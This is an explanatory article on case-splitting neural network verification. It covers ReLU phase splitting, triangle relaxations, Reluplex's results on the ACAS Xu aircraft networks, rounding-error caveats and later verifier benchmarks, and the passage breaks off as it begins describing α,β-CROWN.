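# Case-splitting search in neural network verification: what it can certify, at what size, and how far the result can be trusted

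## The verification question and how case-splitting answers it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated region. The network might be an image classifier whose label should stay the same when the pixels change slightly, or a controller that should never advise an aircraft to hold its course when another one is close ahead. Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can check only a sample. A verifier is a program that analyzes all of them together and returns either a proof or an input on which the network fails.

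Given enough time, complete verifiers always reach one of these two answers, and many do so by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of network uses only linear arithmetic, except for one simple operation at each neuron, which has two modes. Once the verifier has assumed a mode for every neuron, the question is easy to answer, but the number of combinations can double with each neuron. A verifier therefore assumes modes one at a time, discards a whole family of combinations as soon as it can show that the family contains no failure, and backtracks to try the other mode. The earlier it can start discarding combinations, the larger the network it can handle. The discarding also relies on an approximation of the network and on a machine that rounds its numbers, so anyone relying on the proof has to ask whether it still holds for the network itself.

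### Networks, queries and local robustness

A feed-forward network sends numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and obtains a number z. It then applies an activation function to z to get its output a. In a ReLU network (short for "rectified linear unit") that function is max(0, z), which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into 0. For a whole layer at once:

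z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ and a⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the weight matrix, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector of constants, a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and returns its sums as scores. The convolutional layers of image networks fit the same description because they are weighted sums that share some of their weights.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calls the two linear pieces of such a function its phases. A ReLU is in the active phase when z is at least 0, where a = z, and in the inactive phase when z is at most 0, where a = 0. The phases overlap at z = 0, which is harmless because both give a = 0 there, and together they cover every possible input.

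A query is the question of whether any input in a given region makes a network violate a given property of its outputs. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The two definite answers are SAT (satisfiable), which means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable), the answer the network's owner hopes for, which means that none exists and the property holds. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that a verifier can encode any Boolean combination of linear inequalities as extra network layers, which reduces every query to whether a single output can be 0 or less. They also stress that an UNSAT answer requires a proof that no counterexample exists, and that failing to find one is not enough.

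The most common property is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. The maximum norm, ‖·‖∞, measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the region is a box around x in which every coordinate may move by up to δ independently of the others. For a 28-by-28 grey-scale image, all 784 pixel values can change at once. If the classifier picks the label with the highest score, the original label's score minus each rival's score must stay positive throughout the box, which gives one linear inequality per rival label.

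An UNSAT answer to such a query applies only to that one box. It does not show how the network treats photographs outside the box, or whether the label was correct.

### What remains when every phase is known

Suppose the phase of every neuron is fixed. Each a is then either z or 0, so every value in the network, including the outputs, is a linear function of the inputs. The phases add linear conditions, z ≥ 0 for an active neuron and z ≤ 0 for an inactive one. The region is a set of linear limits, and the property is linear too. A counterexample with these phases therefore exists exactly when a list of linear inequalities has a solution, and checking this is a linear program. Computers routinely solve linear programs with thousands of variables, and known algorithms do so in polynomial time.

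Some neurons never need an assumption. The verifier can bound each z by interval arithmetic. It takes the range of every number that enters the sum, then adds up the smallest possible contributions to get a lower bound l and the largest to get an upper bound u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active over the whole region, and if u is at most 0, it is inactive. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable and may need a split.

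With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ possible combinations of phases, each with its own linear program. There may be fewer, because some combinations are contradictory and no input produces them. A hundred unstable neurons allow up to about 10³⁰ combinations, and solving them all at a billion linear programs a second would take about forty trillion years. Katz and colleagues report that solvers which simply enumerate the cases run into this exponential growth in practice. They also proved the problem NP-complete, so nobody expects a method to avoid the growth on every network, but a verifier may be able to avoid it on the networks that people care about.

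### Choosing, propagating and undoing

Verifiers adapt their search from the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure (DPLL), which dates from the early 1960s. DPLL decides whether some assignment of true and false values makes a Boolean formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and every clause must be true for the formula to be true.

Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, describe the procedure as a few rules. Decide gives a value to an unassigned variable and marks it as a choice. When all but one member of a clause are false, the remaining member must be true, and UnitPropagate sets it. If a clause is false, Backtrack returns to the latest marked choice, erases everything after it and flips its value. The flipped value is left unmarked because the search has already tried the other value.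 Fail applies when a clause is false and no marked choice remains, which means the formula has no solution.

The formula "p and (not p or q) and (not p or not q)" shows how the rules work. The procedure first decides that p is true. The second clause then forces q to be true, which makes the third clause false. Backtracking sets p to false, which makes the first clause false. No decision is left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (Dijkstra and Ahrens, 2026), the source of this example, gives a proof, checked by the proof assistant Rocq, that the procedure always stops with the right answer. It also shows that Decide, Backtrack and Fail are enough for a complete procedure, so propagation speeds up the search but is not needed for correctness. Similarly, in neural network verification, better bounding methods change the running time,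 but completeness comes from the exhaustive case analysis.

Networks involve real numbers, and plain DPLL handles only true and false. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues bridge the gap with an architecture that they call DPLL(T), where T stands for a theory such as linear arithmetic. A Boolean engine makes the choices, and a separate theory solver checks whether the statements it has chosen can hold together. Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, gives this example:

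(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1), and y ≥ 0, and x + y ≤ −1

The Boolean engine treats the four inequalities as four unrelated letters, (A or B) and C and D, and sees no obstacle to making A, C and D true. The theory solver finds one at once, because x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 rule out x + y ≤ −1. So the engine backtracks and tries B. From 2x + y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ −1 it follows that x ≥ 2, hence y ≤ −3, which contradicts y ≥ 0. Both options are gone and the formula has no solution. (Working solvers also record each contradictory combination as a new clause, so that the search does not run into it again.)

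The theory solver here receives only a list of constraints with no "or" in it, which is the form a linear-programming solver can handle. It can also check the list before the engine has made all its choices. If ten of a hundred choices already contradict each other, the engine doesn't need to make the other ninety.

For a network, the Boolean choices are the phases of the unstable neurons and the theory is linear arithmetic. Laying out all the choices in advance would be wasteful. In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed that the theory solver pass a case split to the DPLL engine when it needs one. Katz and colleagues use this mechanism for ReLUs, many of which they never have to split.

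However, to reject a partial set of choices early, the solver needs linear constraints for the whole network, including the neurons whose phase is still undecided. For those neurons, the constraint a = max(0, z) is not linear. If the verifier left them out, their outputs could take any value and it would hardly ever reject anything.

### The triangle relaxation

What goes in the place of an unsplit neuron is a set of linear constraints that its real behaviour always satisfies. Take a neuron with l < 0 < u. Between these bounds the graph of the ReLU runs flat from the point (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its sides are three linear inequalities:

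a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The two lower limits follow from a = max(0, z). The upper limit is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). Because the graph bends upwards, this line never passes below it between those two points. Ehlers introduced these constraints, known as the triangle relaxation, in the verifier Planet. More generally, a linear relaxation of a subproblem is any set of linear constraints satisfied by all the values the network can produce there, and by some it cannot.

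The triangle's upper line overshoots the true output most at z = 0, where the overshoot equals −ul/(u − l). With bounds of −4 and 4, this maximum is 2. The width of the bounds alone is a poor guide to the overshoot, as Li, Song and Li (2026) illustrate with two neurons in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. One has bounds −2 and 18 and sits at z = 8, where its upper line overshoots by 1. The other has bounds −4 and 4, less than half as wide, but sits at z = 0, where the overshoot is 2. A verifier that always split the widest neuron would pick the first, even though its overshoot is smaller.

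Tighter bounds make smaller triangles. Ehlers starts with bounds from interval arithmetic, builds the relaxation of the whole network, and then minimises and maximises each neuron's value under that relaxation. This usually narrows the bounds, and the verifier can repeat the process with the new ones. Each round requires solving two linear programs for every variable, so the benefit of further tightening has to be weighed against the extra computation.

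The shape of the relaxation also matters. Bunel and colleagues point out that the relaxation in Reluplex keeps a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z but replaces the triangle's sloping upper bound with the constant bound a ≤ u. They compare the two relaxations on a toy network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. The constant bound allows both neurons to output 4 at once, so −8 looks possible and the search has to continue. Planet's triangles limit the sum of the two neurons' outputs to 4, so it proves the property without splitting.

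### Why rejection is safe, and why splitting completes the search

A reject test checks whether any point satisfies all the linear constraints of a subproblem, including the triangles, and violates the property. If no such point exists, the verifier discards the subproblem and every combination of phases inside it.

The verifier can safely reject a subproblem when its relaxation contains no violation, because the relaxation includes every real behaviour of the network in that subproblem. When the real network runs on any input in the subproblem, its values satisfy all the relaxation's constraints. The weighted sums hold exactly, each split neuron is in the phase the verifier assumed, and for each unsplit neuron the pair (z, a) lies on the ReLU graph, which is inside its triangle. Every split covers both z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, so every input belongs to at least one branch. If the verifier rejects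 every branch, its UNSAT answer is therefore true, which is what it means for a verifier to be sound.

So the guarantee survives this kind of approximation because the error goes in only one direction. The argument holds only if l and u are true bounds and the arithmetic is exact, and floating-point rounding can violate both conditions.

A failed reject test does not prove that the property is false. The point that breaks the property may be spurious, meaning that it satisfies the relaxed constraints but the real network never produces it. A verifier that stopped there would be sound but incomplete, because it would prove some true properties and leave the rest undecided. Gradient-based attacks, by contrast, can find counterexamples but can never show that there are none.

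Splitting restores completeness by making the triangle relaxation exact. When the verifier puts a neuron in its active phase, the lower bound l rises to 0. The triangle's upper side becomes a ≤ uz/u = z, which together with a ≥ z leaves only a = z. In the inactive phase, u falls to 0 and the upper side becomes a ≤ 0, which leaves only a = 0. After at most n splits along any branch, no triangles remain and the relaxation is identical to the network, so the linear program either has no solution or gives a real counterexample. The tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves, so the search ends.

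### Two neurons, worked in full

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the network have two hidden neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

The task is to prove that y stays below 2.5. (It does, since the true maximum is 2, but the verifier does not know that yet.)

Interval arithmetic bounds both z₁ and z₂ between −2 and 2, so both neurons are unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper side of each triangle is a ≤ 2(z + 2)/4, or a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper sides gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this simplifies to y ≤ x₁ + 2, and the maximum of x₁ + 2 is 3. The relaxation allows values above 2.5, so the verifier cannot reject the whole problem and has to split, starting with z₁.

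| Phases assumed | Limit on y under the relaxation | Relaxed maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + 2 | 3, wherever x₁ = 1 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ inactive | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2, at (1, −1) | reject |
| z₁ active | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3, at (1, 1) | split on z₂ |
| z₁ active, z₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) | reject |
| z₁ active, z₂ active | 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 | reject |

When z₁ is inactive, its neuron contributes nothing, so y is at most z₂/2 + 1, the upper side of the other triangle. This bound has a maximum of 2, so the verifier discards this half of the problem without splitting on the phase of z₂.

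In the half with z₁ active, the output is z₁ exactly, plus at most z₂/2 + 1. The maximum is still 3, at the input (1, 1), where z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. At z₂ = 0 the triangle allows the neuron to output 1, its largest overshoot, while the real neuron outputs 0. The real network gives y = 2 at (1, 1), so the point is spurious. Recomputing the bounds would not have helped, because z₂ still ranges from −2 to 2 when z₁ is at least 0. Only splitting on z₂ removes the error, and the maximum is then 2 in both branches.

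Every branch is closed, so the answer is UNSAT. The search ended with three leaves instead of four phase patterns, but it solved five linear programs, while plain enumeration would have solved four. The saving comes with larger problems, because a subproblem with k unsplit neurons covers up to 2ᵏ patterns, and a successful reject test removes them all with one linear program. Here k was 1. With k = 50, the same test would remove up to about 10¹⁵ patterns.

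The excess of 1 at the root arises because the verifier relaxed the neurons separately. Each triangle is already the tightest convex region for its own neuron, but the root relaxation lets both neurons overshoot as if they were unrelated, although both depend on the same x₁ and x₂. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, describes this loss for layers with several neurons and mentions a method, k-ReLU, that relaxes neurons in groups to recover some of it. In this example, relaxing both neurons jointly would recover all of it, because y is a linear function of the two outputs, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex region around it. The bound at the root would then be 2, with no split needed. For large groups of neurons, though, computing such a region takes a great deal of computation.

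If the property is instead that y stays below 1.5, the root relaxation is the same and its maximum is still 3, reached wherever x₁ = 1. The verifier can run the real network on one of these points, say (1, 0). There z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so y = 2, which is not below 1.5. The answer is SAT, with (1, 0) as the counterexample. Anyone can check this answer with one forward pass, without relying on the relaxation, whereas an UNSAT answer depends on the whole tree.

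The amount of work therefore depends on the threshold in the property. If the threshold is above 3, the verifier proves the property at the root. If it is 2 or lower, a single run of the network disproves the property, and only values in between require a search. Bunel and colleagues observed the same effect in robustness queries on convolutional networks, where difficulty depends on the chosen radius as well as the size of the network. They describe such searches as branch and bound, a standard scheme in optimisation. The verifier bounds the output over a subproblem and, if the bound is inconclusive, branches into smaller subproblems. Some of these verifiers branch on the inputs, cutting the box in half instead of fixing a phase, which works well for a handful of inputs but poorly for hundreds of pixels.

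The order of the splits usually matters, though it made no difference in the example because the two neurons are mirror images of each other. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) use a network with z₁ = 2x₁, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and output −ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can fall to −0.5 or lower. If the verifier splits on z₁, the inactive branch has x₁ ≤ 0. Then z₂ cannot be positive either, so the output is 0 and the verifier can discard the branch. If it splits on z₂ instead, it can discard neither branch, since each contains a counterexample, and in the inactive branch z₁ can still be active or inactive. A verifier has to choose a split at every node of the tree, using only the current bounds. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to make this choice on networks for aircraft collision avoidance.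 It cut the average verification time by 5.88% to 56.20% compared with the splitting rules built into the verifier Marabou.

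## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify only very small neural networks, for example ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. That year Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. The networks were prototypes of a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It looks for a counterexample by making small repairs to a trial solution, splits only on ReLUs that these repairs fail to fix, and uses each new bound to settle other ReLUs without a split. Researchers still test verifiers on the same networks and can therefore measure how much faster the search has become.

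### Simplex as a repair procedure

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. A verifier needs only its first phase, which either finds values that satisfy a list of linear constraints or shows that there are none. (The second phase would look for the best solution.)

Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It keeps the equations in a table called the tableau, where each row expresses one "basic" variable as a weighted sum of "non-basic" variables. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations but may leave some values outside their bounds. Simplex moves these back one at a time.

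If a variable outside its bounds is non-basic, simplex changes its value and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it, a step called an update. A basic variable can't be changed directly, because its row determines its value. Simplex first solves that row for one of the non-basic variables and substitutes the result into all the other rows. This step, called a pivot, swaps the roles of the two variables, so an update can then bring the formerly basic one back within its bounds.

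The non-basic variable in this swap must have slack, meaning room to move in the helpful direction without breaking its own bound. A repair can push other variables out of bounds, and simplex repairs those next. But if a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its row has slack, each of those variables is already at its most helpful bound, so no solution exists and simplex returns UNSAT. Reluplex uses the same test for infeasibility.

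### Two variables for each ReLU

Reluplex represents a ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output a. Equations relate z to the preceding layer and a to the following one. The relation a = max(0, z) is not linear, so it stays outside the tableau. Reluplex allows z and a to violate this relation temporarily, just as simplex allows variables to violate their bounds. Extra rules repair a violation by setting z to the current value of a or setting a to max(0, z). Each repair is an update, which can be applied only to a non-basic variable, so if z and a are both basic, Reluplex must pivot first.

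Reluplex repairs all bound violations before it repairs broken pairs. Repairing a pair can cause new bound violations, so the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on that ReLU when the count reaches five, a limit that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. No branch needs more than one split per ReLU, so the search ends if simplex uses a pivot rule that prevents cycling.

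Neither splits nor repairs can lose a counterexample. Repairs consist of pivots, which rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, and updates, which change only the trial values. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, which Reluplex does not use.

### A query solved without splitting

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

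z₁ = x, z₂ = −x, y = a₁ + a₂

The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex puts an equation such as z₁ = x into the tableau by adding a variable for the difference z₁ − x and setting both of its bounds to 0. If the trial values break the equation, this variable is out of bounds, and simplex can repair it like any other.

| Repair | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | What is still wrong |
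|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y, and a₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ differs from max(0, z₁) |
| raise z₁ to match a₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ differs from x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₂ differs from −x |
| lower z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the input. Reluplex worked backwards from the required output to an input that produces it, without assuming a phase.

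### Settling phases through bounds

These repairs help when a counterexample exists. To prove that none exists, Reluplex has to rule out every branch, and it relies heavily on tighter bounds to do so.

Each row of the tableau gives bounds on its basic variable by interval arithmetic. Because pivots rewrite the rows, the same equation can bound different variables at different times, and a limit on the output can tighten the bounds of a neuron several layers earlier. In the small network above, x lies between 0 and 1, so z₂ lies between −1 and 0, the second neuron is inactive, and a₂ = 0. The output equation then gives a₁ = y − a₂, which is at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so the bounds alone determine both neurons' phases.

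Ordinary simplex solvers tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. Reluplex does it more often because tighter bounds can fix a ReLU as active or inactive, which saves a split. After each pivot, Reluplex tightens the bounds of the variable that has just become basic, and every few thousand pivots it goes through all the rows. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds had fixed all the rest.

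Tightening can also push a variable's lower bound above its upper bound. The current branch then contains no solution, and Reluplex undoes the latest split, or often several. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already followed from the fifth. Trying the other phases of the sixth, seventh and eighth splits would lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex drops all three at once and tries the other phase of the fifth. This technique is called back-jumping.

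Another shortcut works only for finding counterexamples. When the lower bound of z is just below 0, Reluplex can treat it as 0 and the neuron as active. Any counterexample found this way is real, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds, because the search excludes any inputs that make z slightly negative.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them to turn or stay on course. Its developers had been working with a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice, but the table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They therefore explored a neural network as a compact replacement, and later replaced it with 45 smaller networks to make each lookup faster. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB.

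The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers restricted the time to nine values, and the previous advice has five possible values. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network, which takes the remaining five inputs. Each network has six fully connected hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs that score the possible advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

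Certifying the earlier system included testing it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests are not enough for the networks, which could fail between the tested points.

### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. Each query tested whether a certain output could reach a given value, and in all eight cases it could. Every solver had four hours per query. Four of them were SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that combine Boolean search with theory solvers, as in DPLL(T). Of these, CVC4 and Z3 solved no queries, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three queries in a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

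According to its logs, Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise. Part of the gap is probably due to how the researchers encoded the ReLUs. They gave each one a pair of on/off switches and a very large constant M, with constraints such as a ≤ M × (on-switch). Such a constraint barely limits the output once the solver relaxes the switches to fractions. If M is 1,000, a switch that is 1% on allows an output of 10, even when z is negative. The triangle relaxation would have been much tighter. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the solvers can prove that a query has no solution, since all eight queries had one.

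### Ten properties of the aircraft networks

The main experiment tested ten properties. The depth in the table is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks | Answer | Seconds | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
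| | 4 | timeout | | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
| | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: strong right | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
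| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

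The proofs of property 1 took four and a half days of computing in total, an average of 2.7 hours per network. This is slow, but the proofs would have been infeasible without pruning. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, about 10⁹⁰, and Reluplex needed an average of only 37,000 splits. The search trees were between 21 and 69 splits deep, so even the longest branches left most ReLUs unsplit. Most branches must also have ended much earlier than the longest ones, because a full tree of depth 47 would contain about 10¹⁴ splits, while 37,000 are only enough for a full tree of depth 15.

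The figure of 2³⁰⁰ somewhat exaggerates the achievement, because some of the 300 ReLUs may have been stable over the whole region and many combinations of phases are contradictory. The search was also fairly slow, at about four splits a second for property 1, because each subproblem can require many pivots.

The size of the input region greatly affects how long verification takes. Network size explains little of the variation in the table, since all 45 networks have 300 ReLUs. Property 3 covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a narrow cone straight ahead, and Reluplex needed 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and most directions, and a single network took 50 hours. Reluplex ran out of time on Property 7, which allows every direction and heading and any distance up to 60,760 feet. In a larger region, more neurons can switch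 phase, and the wider bounds make the relaxation looser.

Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the property too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

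A proof of one of these properties covers only the advice that one network gives. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with existing work on the flight dynamics, which had identified regions where the lookup-table version of the system is safe.

### Robustness at five points

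For one of the networks, the researchers also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points, with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Points 2, 3 and 5 were robust at every radius tested. The table shows how many seconds Reluplex took to prove this at the four larger radii.

| Input | Radius 0.025 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.075 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 2 | 57 | 285 | 1,167 | 5,880 |
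| Point 3 | 53 | 99 | 436 | 863 |
| Point 5 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

When the radius grows fourfold, the time grows by a factor of 16 at point 3, 66 at point 5 and 103 at point 2. At point 1, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 in 609 seconds and found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds. At point 4 the largest safe radius also lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and a binary search over the radius could narrow it down further. The five points thus differ in how much change the network tolerates, so an acceptable radius has to be set for each input separately. (The researchers could prove a global form of robustness, which covers all inputs at once, only for small networks.)

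### Rounding errors and their safeguards

SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, so rounding cannot make their answers wrong. Reluplex instead uses double-precision floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. Katz and colleagues chose this because a large network can require millions of pivots, the fractions can acquire very long numerators and denominators, and exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower.

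Each pivot calculates new coefficients from the old ones, so rounding errors can build up. Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers, and after every 5,000 pivots it measures the accumulated error. To do so, it puts the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, calculates what the basic variables should be, and adds up the differences from their current values. If the sum exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the tableau from the original equations. Rebuilding usually takes far fewer pivots than the search had made, so it introduces less error. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

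The researchers state that these safeguards increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. The measured error covers only the current values of the variables, while a proof depends on their bounds. If Reluplex derives a bound from a slightly inaccurate row, the bound may be slightly too tight and could rule out a real counterexample without affecting the measured error. This hardly matters for a SAT answer, because anyone can check it by running the network on the reported input. But the 41 proofs of property 1 depend on more than 1.5 million splits, and every branch ended with a comparison between rounded numbers, so the proofs fall short of mathematical certainty even if all of them are correct. The researchers propose repeating the decisive calculations in exact arithmetic or producing proofs that a separate program can check.

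### Marabou, the successor

Reluplex was a proof of concept, built on a modified version of the open-source linear-programming solver GLPK. Its successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite with its own linear-programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Marabou also accepts other activation functions and network structures, reads files from common machine-learning software, and can divide the work among several processors.

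Marabou also changes how the verifier derives bounds. The tableau in Reluplex is a flat list of equations that doesn't record which layer each neuron belongs to. Marabou can also reason about the network as a whole, which can determine neurons' phases and shrink the search before simplex runs, although the first version had only limited support for this. Later versions can also output proofs of their UNSAT answers.

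### The same networks in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 current verifiers did on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou did not take part. The 186 instances covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three verifiers solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. They were α,β-CROWN (which runs branch and bound on graphics processors), PyRAT (from the French research institute CEA-List) and Vibecheck (a new program from Stony Brook University).

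The first 45 instances in the published list of run times are evidently property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. For property 6, the run time fell from 50 hours to about 10 seconds. Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

Better hardware accounts for some of this, since the three winners had a graphics processor and 32 virtual processor cores. But nnenum, a verifier that ran on 64 virtual cores without a graphics processor, also proved all 139 true instances, and it took at most 78 seconds on each of the 45 for property 1. Tighter relaxations also help, but splitting is still needed. The organisers included a deliberately simple program, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then bounds the output without splitting.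 It solved 92 of the 186 instances but could not prove property 1 for any network.

These results are weaker evidence about networks with many inputs. The aircraft networks have only five, so a verifier can split the input box instead of the phases. Splitting the input box is rarely practical for images. PyRAT can do it on small problems, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe α,β-CROWN as capable of both kinds of splitting.

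The original ten properties no longer distinguish the best verifiers from one another, but the networks can still be used for harder queries. The 2026 competition added 50 queries in a new format that allows a property to involve several networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT solved 40, and Vibecheck solved 38.

Reluplex reported counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks on which it tested property 2, and a proof for the other one. The 2026 list appears to have 34 counterexamples and two proofs for the same networks, so the two sets of results contradict each other on at least one network. Neither publication mentions the difference. Reluplex may have accepted a point that satisfies the constraints only up to a rounding error, the two versions of the property may differ slightly, or the 2017 table may contain a counting mistake. Five of the 2026 verifiers agree on both proofs, which makes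 an error by those verifiers less likely.

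## α,β-CROWN: branch and bound on graphics processors

Image classifiers can have thousands of inputs and thousands of ReLUs. Splitting the input box works well on the five inputs of an aircraft network but is impractical with thousands, so the verifier has to split on ReLU phases and close a very large number of subproblems. α,β-CROWN replaces the linear program at each subproblem with matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can run for thousands of subproblems at once.

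### The linear program at every node

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), Bunel and colleagues showed that SMT-based verifiers, such as Reluplex and Planet, and verifiers that use an integer-programming solver are all forms of branch and bound. An integer-programming solver lets each ReLU's on/off variable take fractional values, solves the resulting linear program, and then branches by fixing one variable to on or off, which chooses that ReLU's phase. The verifiers differ in how they pick, split and bound subproblems, so researchers can replace one of these steps and keep the others.

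Bounding was the slow part. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared verifiers on three classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. There were 100 robustness queries for each network, with a limit of one hour per query. On Base, a verifier that solved linear programs processed an average of 1,021 subproblems in 2,368 seconds, more than two seconds each, and timed out on 36% of the queries.

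A GPU does little to speed up such a solver, because GPUs are fast when they apply the same operation to many sets of numbers at once. Simplex performs a long sequence of pivots, each dependent on the one before, and two subproblems rarely need the same sequence.

### Bounding a network backwards

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds a network's output without a linear-programming solver. To find a lower bound, it works from the output back to the input:

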